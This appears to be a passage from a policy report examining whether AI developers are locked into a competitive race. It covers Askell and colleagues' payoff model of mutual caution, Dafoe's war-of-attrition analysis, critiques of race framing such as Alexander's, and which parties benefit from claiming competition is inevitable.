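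Askell and colleagues asked in 2019 whether and when competition would make AI companies careless. They start from the standard economics of product safety, in which a market can produce about the right amount of care if buyers can judge safety and bear the harm themselves, and companies know how safe their own products are. AI may meet none of these conditions, and regulation may not make up for this, because companies can move abroad and regulators may not understand the technology.

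Competition adds a further problem only under three conditions. Safety must take money and time that a company could have used to go faster. Coming first must be worth more than coming second. And trying to lead must be a better strategy than following closely, which isn't true in every industry.

Askell and colleagues also doubt that AI development has a finish line. It may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which case their analysis applies only while several companies are competing for a lead that none has secured. A company with a very long lead has less reason to give up safety for speed.

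They then work out when a company should be careful if it isn't sure that its rival will be. Let $a$ be its payoff if both are careful, $b$ if it is careful alone, $c$ if only the rival is careful, and $d$ if neither is. If the rival will be careful with probability $p$, being careful is better when

$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d.$$

Anything that raises $p$, $a$ or $b$, or lowers $c$ or $d$, therefore helps. In the assurance game near the beginning of this report, where being careful meant delaying a release, $a$ was 3, $b$ was 0, $c$ was 2 and $d$ was 1. Changing one payoff at a time by half a point has these effects:

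| Factor, as Askell and colleagues name it | Change | Trust needed ($p$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Above 50% |
| Shared upside | $a$ rises to 3.5 | Above 40% |
| Low exposure | $b$ rises to 0.5 | Above 33% |
| Low advantage | $c$ falls to 1.5 | Above 40% |
| Shared downside | $d$ falls to 0.5 | Above 33% |

The fifth factor is trust itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, where $c$ was 4, none of these changes would be enough, however much the companies trusted each other.

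The factors explain how outside pressure works. A fine for careless releases lowers $c$ and $d$, and customers who pay extra for safety raise $a$ and $b$. Askell and colleagues also recommend steps that the industry could take itself:

- Correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do.
- Work together on safety research and other shared problems, within antitrust law.
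- Open more of the development process to outsiders, preferably a little at a time, so that nobody risks much at any one step.
- Reward high standards, for example with early access to the newest computing hardware.

Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes for industry self-regulation. They report that the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations generally has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care. One possible reason is that a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real penalties.

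Askell and colleagues write that it is "far from a foregone conclusion" that these problems will arise, or that they will last if they do. They largely study competition rather than assume it, and they call for research on how outcomes depend on who is developing AI, how many developers there are and what they are building.

The paper by Askell and colleagues doesn't estimate the payoffs of any real company, so it can't show which game the companies are playing. It also treats care as all or nothing, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a company might be careless without meaning to be. They cite a 2018 promise by OpenAI, then their employer, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The promise implies that racing is a choice, but it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival deserves its help.

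### How far would rivals push each other?

Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and later joined Google DeepMind, has both defended the premise and tested its limits. EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics* credits him with the claim that the pressure to cut corners is potentially "close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for an AI catastrophe. But in the sentence it then quotes, Dafoe makes the much weaker claim that competitors "will be pressured to choose a sub-optimal level of caution" if being first or ahead brings large returns.

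Plausibly, caution is close to necessary and sufficient for safety, and competition matters because it erodes caution. The stronger claim, that competition is itself necessary and sufficient for catastrophe, would be hard to defend. It implies that a monopolist could never cause a catastrophe by mistake and that every race would end in one.

Dafoe's later work doesn't treat racing as sufficient. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022) uses a war of attrition model, in which two sides keep raising the risk until one gives up. Under standard assumptions, each side's losses average a third of the prize's value. So a leader who thought winning would be as good as a nuclear war would be bad might accept a 33 percent chance of war. That is a terrible risk, but Dafoe points out that the rivals "don't race all the way to the bottom".

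Real leaders might go further than the model predicts if they are overconfident, care about winning for its own sake, or each believe the other is the reckless one. Dafoe repeats an economists' joke that the quick way to raise $100 is to auction $10 and make every bidder pay, because some people will keep bidding to avoid losing what they have already spent.

In a discussion of his 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe defined competitive pressure as how much a little more effort improves the chance of winning. If the contest is a lottery, or one side is hopelessly behind, the pressure is close to zero even though there are rivals. It is highest when the rivals are nearly even. Evidence that several companies are building AI is therefore not enough to show that they are under strong pressure.

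Dafoe defends the premise most directly in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He says that new technology only opens a door, but military and economic competition "forces us through", because a group that adopts a useful technology gains on any group that doesn't. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked about scholars who think that people say "we have no choice" to excuse harmful decisions. Dafoe replied that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of what is possible, or they will waste their effort where the system resists change.

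His evidence includes Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and the return of Germany and Japan to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of the Second World War. These cases show that a broad trend can survive many separate decisions, and even a catastrophe. But nobody was trying to stop either trend with a rule that bound every competitor, so they are weak evidence about what such a rule would do.

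### Is there a race to win?

Talk about competition can also make it stronger or weaker. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of describing AI development as a race separately from the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners. They didn't claim the race was imaginary, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Their paper shared a best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, so the field had noticed the problem years before ChatGPT. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), with essays by diplomats, economists and national security experts, also challenges the idea of AI as a zero-sum competition.

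In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), Scott Alexander asks who won the races for electricity, cars and computers. Some inventors got rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind has a slightly worse version.

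Alexander allows two exceptions. In the first, somebody has learned how to align AI, and careful developers need to reach dangerous capabilities before careless ones do. In the second, AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. But he expects that nobody could control an AI that changed so fast, so alignment would matter more than winning. He accuses some people of wanting "to have it both ways" by dismissing alignment on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology, then refusing to slow down on the grounds that AI is a race their country has to win.

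The argument is strong against anyone who holds both views, but it leaves out slower self-improvement, in which a lead of several months might be valuable and developers might still keep control. Alexander doubted in 2023 that AI would improve itself quickly, but that possibility is harder to dismiss now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

His examples also do little to weaken the commercial version of the premise. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates made fortunes without making their countries supreme. A company will hurry if being early makes it rich, whether or not its country gains anything.

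### Where the charge is fair

Whether safety writers have examined the premise depends on the kind of writing. In this table, varying the premise means asking what would happen if competition were weaker, stronger or absent, and defending it means giving reasons to expect it to hold.

| Kind of writing | Varied | Defended | Only stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, Fudenberg and Koh, Roussel and colleagues | Seldom | Tan |
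| Informal risk arguments | Grace | Carlsmith (2021), Yudkowsky | Cotra, openly as an assumption |
| Company statements | OpenAI's 2018 promise | Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, briefly | Jared Kaplan on competitors "blazing ahead" |
| Advocacy | Alexander (2023), the AI Futures Project | Aschenbrenner | Hunter Ash, Marc Andreessen |

The charge of leaving the premise unexamined is least fair to the formal models, which are mainly meant for varying the competition. The 2013 paper already named the number of teams and their enmity as things to change. But modellers seldom explain the values they vary. Gan calculates how a fourth developer would change the risk, for example, but does not explain why one would enter or what law would keep it out. Most of the models also assume a prize for coming first. A critic could fairly say that modellers study the effects of competition much more than its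 causes.

Informal arguments are more mixed. Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides, and Grace, who also works in the field, complains that people treat economic incentives as unlimited. Much technical research doesn't mention competition. A paper on how to detect deception doesn't need to, because its method would be useful however many developers there were, but such work can't show that anyone will use the method.

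The charge that the premise goes unexamined applies best to company statements. When a developer says it can't hold back alone, it usually describes its rivals' behaviour as fixed, although those rivals are partly reacting to what the developer itself does.

### Who gains if competition is inevitable

Some of the people who call the race unavoidable would gain if governments believed them. According to Dafoe's 2022 chapter, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, he was prepared to say that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies" if anyone suggested it. If Congress had accepted that argument, he would have kept control of the whole company.

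Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the same message through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, and lighter regulation would save those companies money.

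Developers known for caution also benefit from the premise. If a race is certain, a company can justify building dangerous systems by arguing that somebody worse would otherwise build them, and it can drop a burdensome promise without seeming reckless. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it narrowed its promise to delay dangerous development.

The speakers may still be sincere and correct. Zuckerberg's prediction about Chinese companies could have been true even though it suited him. But a government considering whether to break up his company has good reason to look for evidence from other sources.
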